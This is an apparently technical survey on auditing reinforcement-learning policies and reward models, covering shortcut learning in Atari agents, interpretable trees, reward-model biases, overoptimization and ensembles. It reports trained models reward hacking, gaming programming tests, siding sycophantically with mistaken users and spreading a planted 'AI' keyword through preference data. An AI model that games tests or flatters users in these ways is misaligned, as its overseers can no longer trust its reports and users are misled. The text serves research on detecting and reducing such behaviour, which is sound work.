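Hiding the opponent might confuse a network simply because the screen looks unfamiliar, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) used a "lazy" opponent, which stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. A PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while an agent trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the altered game is not too hard to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) repeated the test with more algorithms. Most scores fell sharply, including a deep Q-network's, which went from 19 to −15. IMPALA, which has a different network design, fell only from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

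The policy can learn this shortcut even from a perfect critic, because following the paddle earns almost the same reward as following the ball as long as the two move together. Checking the critic's predictions against real returns in ordinary games would not have exposed the problem. The auditor has to change the game so that the paddle and the ball no longer move together.

The tree learned the same shortcut as the neural network, so readability made the fault easier to find but did not prevent it. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, argue that symbolic agents in general can learn such shortcuts, because describing the screen as named objects does not separate two objects that move together. Their own tool, which searches for readable equations that describe how a game works, had a similar problem. For Pong, it produced an equation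 in which the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's speed. The paddle actually moves towards the ball's height, but that rule is more complicated, and the search selected the simpler equation.

Readable policies may still be somewhat more robust. In the altered games that Blüml and colleagues tested, the tree-based agents lost about 20% of their performance overall, the smallest drop of any agent type. Colour changes did not affect them, but they still did badly on many gameplay changes.

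### What a reader can establish

A tree or program shows which inputs it uses and what it does in any state. For example, Vos and Verwer print a four-leaf tree that balances a pole on a cart. If the pole is leaning left and turning left, the tree pushes the cart left, which swings the pole back. A reader who knows some physics can check all four cases in a minute.

Until a policy is simplified, it may appear to use inputs that don't affect its output. One of Deproost and colleagues' programs appears to use x to set its horizontal movement, but x occurs only in a branch that can never run, because the condition for skipping it is always true. The horizontal movement therefore depends only on y. Their fitness score rewarded programs for using more of the state variables, which may explain why the useless branch survived.

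Pruning of this kind leaves behaviour unchanged. Vos and Verwer similarly merge neighbouring leaves that choose the same action. Their tree for a harder task, in which the cart must first swing the pole upright, still has 29 nodes after merging, and they suggest that it may be too large to interpret completely. VIPER's controller for a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a computer can always list the rules behind a large tree's choice, but a person could not work through the tree by hand.

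Capping a policy's size can lower its performance. VIPER's Pong tree needed 127 nodes to score 20 and 769 to score 21. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how readable a policy is. Studies with human readers are expensive, so some researchers use proxies such as the time a policy takes to compute an action. By such measures, a small neural network might count as more readable than a very deep tree. These measures estimate how much effort it takes to follow a policy, and they give little evidence of whether the policy is right.

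### What a solver can prove

A better argument for trees is that a computer can check them exhaustively. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree divides the possible states into regions and takes one fixed action in each. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the whole game can be written as a set of linear inequalities. The tree never loses if, from every starting state in the upper half of the screen, the ball is heading back up within 40 steps, so the researchers used a solver to search for a counterexample.

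The solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen, even though the 31-node tree had a perfect average over 50 games. The original neural network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. The researchers located the region where the tree was choosing badly and added one node at the top to override its choices there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. Fixing a comparable fault in a neural network would usually mean retraining it, with no guarantee that the rest of its behavior would stay the same.

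These proofs require equations for the environment. Bastani and colleagues had none for the real Atari game, so there they could check only how far a state could change before the tree switched to another action. A proof also covers only the property that someone thought to specify. One of their pole-balancing trees earned the maximum reward, but neither the tree nor the network it came from was stable in the engineering sense, which requires the pole to settle upright. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to copy a different teacher, one designed for stability.

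### What reading leaves open

Without equations to check against, nobody can tell from a tree alone whether its numbers are right. Vos and Verwer's swing-up tree starts steering the cart back towards the centre when its position falls to −0.897 or rises above 0.912. The near-symmetry is reassuring, but −0.7 would look just as sensible as −0.897. To test a threshold, an auditor can start the simulator on either side of it, force each action in turn, let the tree choose the later actions and compare the rewards. The auditor can at least see from the tree where to run these tests, which isn't possible with a neural policy.

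The same test can reveal states that a teacher or critic evaluated incorrectly, which the finished rules do not record. With VIPER, an auditor who still has the teacher can also recalculate the weights and concentrate on states with low weights. A low weight means either that the choice of action doesn't matter in that state or that it does and the teacher's estimates are wrong.

Behaviour that training never produced is even harder to notice. In the game Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents tended to stay there and punch. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, which should make the climb easy, a PPO agent's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. A tree trained the same way would still have a leaf with an action for every position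 on the upper floors. A leaf never reached in training looks the same as one tested thousands of times, so an auditor needs the number of training visits to each leaf as well as the tree.

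## Testing a reward model for preferences nobody asked for

An auditor can check a control policy by running it in the game and counting the points, but has no such check for a reward model that scores language. The reward model learns what people want only from their choices between pairs of answers, and many different ways of scoring can fit the same choices.

### What the comparisons leave open

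Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88%. The training loss given earlier is the negative logarithm of the probability this formula assigns to the choice a person made, so minimizing it makes the recorded choices as likely as possible.

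Suppose the shop trains a reward model of the form r = a·q + b·t, where q is 1 if the answer is correct and t is 1 if it cites a section of the returns rules. The formula then depends on a·Δq + b·Δt, where Δq and Δt are the differences in q and t between the two answers. If, in every pair, both answers cite a section or neither does, Δt is always zero and any value of b fits equally well. The gradient for b is also zero, so training leaves b at its initial value.

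Suppose a reward model gives a points for correctness and b points for citing a section. If the correct answer always cites a section and the wrong one never does, the data determine only the sum a + b. A model with a = 2 and b = 0 then predicts the same choices as one with a = 0 and b = 2, but the second gives two points to a wrong answer that cites a section and none to a correct answer that doesn't.

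Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and have the same gaps, so both models would get the same accuracy on them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity either. New pairs that vary the trait can help, but someone first has to know which trait to vary. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes retraining reward models on rewritten answers, with 1,000 examples for length and 750 each for structure and jargon.

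### Values inherited from the base model

Engineers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, to output a score instead of text. If the training comparisons don't determine a preference, the reward model may inherit one from the base model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences with a one-token test. The auditor asks a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer, and sorts the tokens by score. The test needs no sampling or rewriting, and it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. To measure values, the researchers used a psychological word list that separates agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" or "success") from communion (relationships,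 as in "love" or "family").

They tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. All ten models do well on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, so a good result there does not rule out such differences.

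To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a Llama base and a Gemma base with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted, even with about 77,000 comparisons. In further runs, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a model built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The Llama and Gemma base models show the same contrast in their word probabilities before any preference training.

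One-word answers limit the questions an auditor can ask. Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring multi-token answers found similar patterns, but this is only preliminary evidence about full-length replies.

### Preferences learned from labels and from the policy

A label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward a trait that often accompanies good answers instead of the quality itself. Labels may also favour the style of the models that wrote the answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores rise or fall as an answer becomes more typical of one language model than of others. The average correlation was about 0.1, but every reward model they tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. They suspect that the training data causes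 this, but did not test it directly.

The policy can also introduce a bias, because developers often collect comparisons between answers that the policy wrote. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) call this "alignment tampering" in a paper of that name. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

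Only the winning answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.12%. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. They were right to prefer those answers, but the resulting data made the keyword look valuable. This can happen without the policy detecting that it is in training.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between keyword and quality deliberately and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. But their results suggest that a small share of affected pairs could matter. When they mixed such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, the bias grew under selection once those pairs made up 5% of the data.

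### Scoring matched answers

The most direct test for a suspected preference changes one trait of an answer and leaves the rest alone. The auditor has a language model rewrite each answer in a set to add or remove the trait, scores both versions with the reward model, and averages the differences in score. A difference is evidence of an unwanted preference only if people, or a trusted substitute for them, don't have the same preference.

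Hahm and colleagues ran this test on the reward model trained on their skewed comparisons. In 1,000 pairs with otherwise similar content, the version containing "AI" scored higher 76.9% of the time. The average score was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. From that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the keyword version 65% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had ranked the training answers, chose the version without the keyword in 79.4% of similar pairs, so the reward model had acquired a preference that its labeller did not have.

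An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can automate the search. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, did this for Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard:

1. Sample answers to prompts on one topic, score them, and ask a language model which traits seem more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. Test each suggested trait on matched answers, and have an LLM judge compare the same pairs.
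3. Keep the traits that the reward model favours and the judge does not, ask for variations on them, and test again.
4. Repeat the test on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, of which ten held up in a final test. One was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it after sampling an answer that contained a typo. It tested typos and then doubled words, neither of which raised the score, and then extra spacing, which did. The researchers followed up a related finding by testing invented details in answers about fictitious events. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for the invented version, but the judge preferred that version only 15.6% of the time.

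Results can depend heavily on the prompts. Putting an answer in list form changed the score by 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts but by 2.30 points when users asked for how-to guides. The search can also miss traits that are rare in the sampled answers, since the language model proposes only traits that appear in them. Triple spacing will affect training only if the policy sometimes produces it.

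Another difficulty is that a model asked to add a list may also tidy the prose. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting each response twice, first to change the trait and then to change it back. The auditor compares the two rewrites with each other, since both contain the rewriter's side effects.

Matched answers can also test whether a plausible explanation of a score is right. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why one answer outscored another. They then added the trait it named to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation was right, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it. The best explainer passed both tests only 48% of the time. GPT-4o, without this training, passed 36% of the time on the same reward model. Some failures may come from poor rewrites rather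 than wrong explanations.

### Length, overconfidence and sycophancy in five reward models

Fein and colleagues used controlled comparisons to test five reward models. Four are at or near the top of current leaderboards, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171 and a padded correct one averaging 477. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five models showed a significant gap. The DeBERTa model favoured padding, while several newer models penalized it so much that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove a preference for length,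 and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can overcorrect.

The test for overconfidence added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. All five models scored plainly stated wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The wording of a hedge may matter, though. He and colleagues found signs that a different reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, favors precise statements of uncertainty, such as a percentage range. These can make an answer look more credible without improving it.

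Fein and colleagues also tried low, medium and high confidence labels on each correct answer and recorded which label scored best. They then calculated the rank correlation between that label and whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

The sycophancy test added a user's suggested answer to each question. It used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so favoring a user's wrong answer was clearly an error.

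| Reward model | Sides with a mistaken user | Sides with a correct user | Confidence–correctness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |

The AllenAI model sided with the user more than half the time when the user was wrong. An auditor who looked only at cases where the user was right would miss this and rate the model best.

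### Probing internal activations

An auditor with access to the network's internals can look for a trait in its activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. Fein and colleagues collected the final-layer activations for answers with and without a trait, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents the trait. If h is the activation for a new answer, p·h measures how strongly the trait appears in h.

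Many reward models compute the score in a final linear step, r = w·h + c, where w is a fixed list of weights and c is a constant. The trait direction p contributes (w·p)(p·h) to the score. If w·p is 0.5 and two answers have p·h values of 4 and 1, the direction accounts for 1.5 points of the difference between their scores. Replacing h with h − α(p·h)p removes all of that contribution when α = 1 and half of it when α = 0.5.

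This worked reasonably well for length. With 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. For confidence, full removal raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the direction also contained useful information about whether the answer was right.

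The method did not work for sycophancy, because removing the sycophancy direction could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. The direction a probe finds for a trait may also affect behavior worth keeping.

An auditor can also train a classifier to find exploits that nobody has named. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The Hacker, a language model, learns to write answers that get high scores from a frozen reward model without being detected by the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. Afterwards, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers while a new policy trains.

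With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after ordinary PPO and 36.4% with the Auditor. In programming tasks, the share of answers that gamed the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% under PPO and was 18.4% with the Auditor.

Beigi and colleagues choose training examples of exploits by looking for high-scoring answers whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction, one unlike the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. This selection may miss exploits when the preferred answers already have an unwanted trait, as in alignment tampering, because an exploit that uses the trait shifts activations in the usual direction.

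### Fixing one bias can worsen another

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one of the Skywork reward models, with a penalty for every token. As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither change occurred in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both.

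Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. When a correction reduces the reward for one trait, training reinforces others that still raise the score. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from shortening the answers.

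A fixed set of test answers can miss such an effect. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is a policy

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and π_ref is the starting policy. The outcome depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write, and a fixed test set need not contain that information. Lamparth and colleagues proved that one reward model, with one correction and one set of test results, can improve matters for one starting policy and harm them for another. This holds for any score computed on the fixed set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it.

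They also re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. Pooled across prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four newer models all penalized length after the correction. In three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before.

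They recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two starting policies, either in a short training run or by best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The auditor then compares the answers' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy with results from the uncorrected model. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. Even this check covers only the traits the auditor measures.

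### When an unbiased reward model still selects a bias

The matched-answer test varies only the trait, but in training, answers also differ in other ways. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models, all of which scored matched answers higher *without* the keyword "AI", for best-of-N selection among answers from their specially trained policy. Answers with the keyword became more common as N grew, because that policy's keyword answers were better in other ways.

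Suppose the keyword lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points, but answers containing it score 1.0 point higher for being more helpful. The matched test correctly gives −0.2, while selection depends on the total difference of +0.8. An auditor therefore also needs to measure the average score of the policy's own answers with the trait minus the average score of those without it. When Hahm and colleagues trained another policy whose answers with the keyword were about as good as those without it, selection no longer made the keyword more common.

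Three existing reward-modelling methods designed to resist reward hacking either let the keyword spread or limited it but produced smaller gains in quality. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually suppressed the keyword's growth, but also slowed improvement. The researchers also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a policy's answers form separate high-scoring and low-scoring clusters. This check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and two for an ordinary one, but its false-positive rate of 56% was too high for practical use.

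### Evaluators that people can read

Some of this testing might be unnecessary if people could read the evaluator. One option is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that an LLM judge applies. People can read the criteria and edit any they disagree with. One disadvantage, which OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, is that developers calibrate rubrics against only a small set of human preferences, whereas reward models learn from large-scale human data.

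OpenAI tries to combine the two by searching for a rubric that makes a judge reproduce a reward model's preferences as closely as possible. Such a rubric could give an auditor a readable list of suspected preferences to test. But as in training the reward model, agreement is measured only on a set of pairs. If a trait never varies within the pairs, the rubric can omit it and still match perfectly. The model that applies the rubric also remains opaque.

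Another option is to name the quantities inside the reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues build a reward model, SARM, from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a larger set of components, only a few of which are active at once. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a similar network to tie components to named traits such as length and confidence, then adjust the final weights to reduce those traits' influence.

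The best evidence for naming features is that it allows targeted repairs. On a set of comparisons where style conflicts with human preference, Liu and colleagues raised one reward model's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%. The average gain across five models was 18 points. They also trained policies with an edited reward model, and these were less verbose and sycophantic at similar quality. Training policies goes further than testing on a fixed benchmark, but they did not report the policies' confidence, the trait that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

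Written explanations can also guide repairs. He et al. retrained reward models on examples targeting the biases their explainer found. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations.

A set of named features can also be incomplete. Liu and colleagues' method covers only traits that someone listed in advance. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that an early attempt did not find all the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues had less success finding biases with sparse autoencoders than with matched answers.

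Even a complete list of a reward model's features would not prevent a bias from spreading along with quality. Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models, including SARM, with the "AI" keyword. SARM scored matched answers higher without the keyword, yet best-of-N selection with SARM still made answers containing it more common.

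## How much of a reward error ends up in the trained model

A matched-answer test measures a reward model's bias in points of reward, but an auditor also needs to know how often the trained model will show the favoured trait. The same bonus of 0.1 points can leave a trait rare or make it appear in most answers.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y. With a KL penalty of strength β, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

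Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

while the probabilities still add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero when

r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + μ = 0

So log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant shared by all answers, which gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then divides by Z, the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that setting a fixed limit on KL divergence leads to the same family of policies as penalizing it.

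Suppose 2% of the starting policy's answers cite a section number and the reward model gives those answers an unintended bonus of 0.1. If the bonus is independent of everything else that affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of a citation by e^(0.1/β). The starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5% |
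| 0.05 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so a bias that looked minor in one run can dominate the next, even with the same reward model.

The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in a trait's share without it:

new share − old share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

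Here p is the trait's starting share, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's answers with and without the trait. The trait becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimization is weak, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. When it is strong, the highest-scoring answers largely determine m₁ and m₀, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few of these answers can reverse the direction of the change.

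For example, suppose scores are 0.1 points lower on average for answers with the trait but vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with 0.05 for other answers. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the trait's share falls from 2% to 1.2% at β = 0.05 but rises to 62% at β = 0.02. In a trial run with a strong penalty, the trait would appear to be disappearing.

### Low average error and high regret

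A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than a policy trained on the true reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with low average error can still yield a policy with high regret.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how a small average reward error can produce a much worse model. Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 0, and 0.1% are bad, with a true reward of −1. A judge scores the good answers correctly but gives the bad ones 0.2. The judge's average squared error is 0.001 × 1.2², or about 0.0014, so the judge looks excellent on any ordinary sample. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy under this judge gives bad answers 96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96.

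The average error is small because bad answers are rare, and it stays a fair description of the judge only while they remain rare. Training makes them common, and the judge's error on them then counts almost in full. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, express this step as an inequality:

average error on the trained policy's answers ≤ C × √(average squared error on the training answers)

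The factor C is the square root of the average of (π/π₀)² over the training answers, so it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on answers that were rare in training. In the example, C is about 30 and the other square root in the bound is 0.038. Their product, 1.15, exactly equals the judge's average error on the trained policy's answers, so the bound cannot be tightened in general.

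Whether more expert labels help depends on which answers are labelled. Suppose the bad answers come in 100 equally likely forms, and each label corrects the judge on only one form. According to Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, if an engineer labels 71,000 of the starting policy's answers, there is a 95% probability that the trained policy will still give bad answers more than 70% of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough if the engineer instead samples from the policy produced by optimizing against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on that policy's rarer answers. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, this kind of sampling reduced reward hacking, while labelling the starting policy's answers did not.

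Forecasts of training outcomes have the same weakness. *PoEM* (2026), which uses existing policies to predict the results of reinforcement learning, warns that a rare exploit missing from the calibration answers can dominate the outcome without changing the measured coverage.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, treated each in turn as the true reward, and optimized policies against the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement a policy achieved was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. For PPO, the most informative test pairs paired a very good answer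 with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. Accuracy also predicted regret better when the test set had more answers per prompt.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of what happens as optimization continues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

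The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted two curves:

best-of-N: gold gain = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b shrinks as the reward model gets larger. The whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak on the best-of-N curve, and at about 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The formula then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

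The researchers mainly attribute the fall in true quality to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its score no longer tracks quality. Random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would partly select for noise, but true quality would keep rising.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although the paper warns that this may depend on the settings. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so an auditor can't compare KL figures across methods.

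*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

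σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), a larger budget adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

The rule was tested with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with the square root of log M, and the fit explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. The tests used answers selected or reweighted from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs to be tested on trained policies.

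Trained policies may not reach the theoretical optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to this limit, but PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model, fell well short. The formula for π* therefore predicts the outcome of best-of-N selection better than that of a reinforcement learning run.

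### What an ensemble removes

One common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of this approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious methods from that study: taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the reward models disagree.

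Suppose one of five reward models gives the 0.1 bonus for citing a section number and the other four do not. Averaging their scores cuts the bonus to 0.02. At β = 0.02, the share of outputs that cite a section number then rises from 2% to about 5%, instead of to 75% with the full bonus. If all five give the bonus, averaging does not reduce it.

Reward models often share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but some reward hacking remained even in the better ensembles because every member made similar mistakes.

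Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J evaluators as

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

where σ² is now the variance of one evaluator's error and ρ is the average correlation between errors. With ρ = 0.5, five evaluators are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Disagreement among the evaluators cannot reveal the shared part of their errors. If all of them overrate an answer by 0.1, their scores are the same as if the answer were 0.1 better and they had rated it correctly. Only a gold check can distinguish these cases. Afrin and Shihab also show that random noise in the gold check looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators, so the check must be reliable.

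### A planted bias that mostly stayed in the reward model

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, found much weaker transmission than the formula for π* would suggest. They wanted a way to detect whether a company trains on documents its users upload. In 1% of the training examples, they put a marker in the document and added an instruction to the question telling the model to insert a certain string into its answer if the marker was present. They slightly biased the feedback towards answers that contained the string.

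The reward model learned the preference. The marker raised its score for outputs containing the string by 0.48 points on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 points on meeting summaries. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the string by only about 0.08 on question answering and 0.12 on summaries. Chen and colleagues divide the policy increases by the reward increases and conclude that 17% to 23% of the bias reached the policy.

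That percentage doesn't carry over to other pipelines, because it divides a change in log-probability by a difference in reward points. At the KL optimum, a reward difference would change the log-probability of a rare string by roughly that difference divided by the KL coefficient, β. The experiments used a β of 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. Even with β at 0.04, a reward difference of 0.48 would change the log-probability by about 12, compared with the observed 0.08. This comparison is rough, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but the gap is so large that the policies must have stopped far short of the optimum.

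Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes during training. Chen and colleagues note that the policy cannot learn a string this way if it almost never produces it, so they put an explicit instruction in the question. They also trained for only one pass through the data. The effect weakened when they planted the string in 0.5% of examples and almost vanished at 0.1%. Switching between PPO and GRPO made no significant difference.

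### Amplification or attenuation

A rare trait spreads slowly at first because its policy gradient is small. In the simplest case, where one adjustable number controls the trait, the gradient is the bonus times p(1 − p), with p the share of answers that have the trait. For a bonus of 0.1, the gradient is 0.025 when half the answers have the trait, 0.002 at 2%, and 0.0000001 at one in a million. It grows as the trait spreads, so the same reward error can have almost no effect in a short run and a large effect in a longer one.

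Sampling is another obstacle, because the algorithm gets no direct information about a trait's reward from a group of answers that lacks the trait. With eight answers per prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, about 15% of groups will include a trait that starts in 2% of answers. If the trait starts in only one of every 100,000 answers, the figure is 0.008%.

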